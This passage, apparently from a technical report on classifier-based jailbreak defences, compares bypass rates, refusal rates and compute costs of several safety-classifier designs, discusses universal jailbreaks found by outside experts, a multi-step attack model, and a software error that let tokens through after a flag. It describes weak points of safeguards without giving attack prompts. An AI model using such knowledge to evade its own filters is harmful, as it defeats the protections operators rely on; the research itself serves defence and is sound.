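| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% | 100% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Small classifier first, larger one if needed | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Final system, with a probe first | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The reduction in compute is clear, but the improvement in robustness is less certain. The final system was bypassed only once, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.03 to 5.6 bypasses per 198,000 queries. That interval includes the oldest system's rate, equivalent to 3.7 per 198,000. The tests also used different guarded models, and some used different questions and payments.

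No tester found a universal jailbreak for the final system. Participants in the bounty programme didn't find one for the system in the third row either, but experts outside the programme later did, with substantial effort and automated tools. So failing to find one in a test of this size doesn't show that none exists.

None of these systems used restricted Wasserstein training, so the results show how well conventional classifiers can do against attackers who adapt. A new method would have to improve on those results at a similar refusal rate.

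### When one success is enough

How much a single success matters depends on the harm. One abusive image causes harm immediately, while making a weapon may require correct answers to many questions. Sharma and colleagues use a simple model in which an attacker has an independent 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. An attacker who needs a detailed answer at every step has a 0.6% chance of completing 10 steps and a 0.004% chance of completing 20.

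Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the weak point is the assumption that steps are independent. A universal jailbreak works on most questions, so an attacker who gets through one step with it will probably get through the rest. This is why Anthropic's tests focus on universal jailbreaks instead of the average share of attacks blocked.

An unlabelled log cannot support training against the worst single input instead of the average. Because the true labels are unknown, this objective must consider each logged input under both labels, and whatever score the classifier gives, one of the two labels produces a log loss of at least 0.693. The largest loss stays at that minimum only if every logged input scores 0.5, which does not separate harmful inputs from harmless ones. Guarding against single failures therefore requires labels, or some limit on which labels are plausible.

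Operators therefore need defences that work after the classifier has failed, such as reviewing accounts and quickly adding new attacks to the training data. They also need to test the whole system. In the 2025 red-team test, one report at first looked like a universal jailbreak. The classifier had flagged the harmful answers, but a software error let up to 128 more tokens through after each flag.
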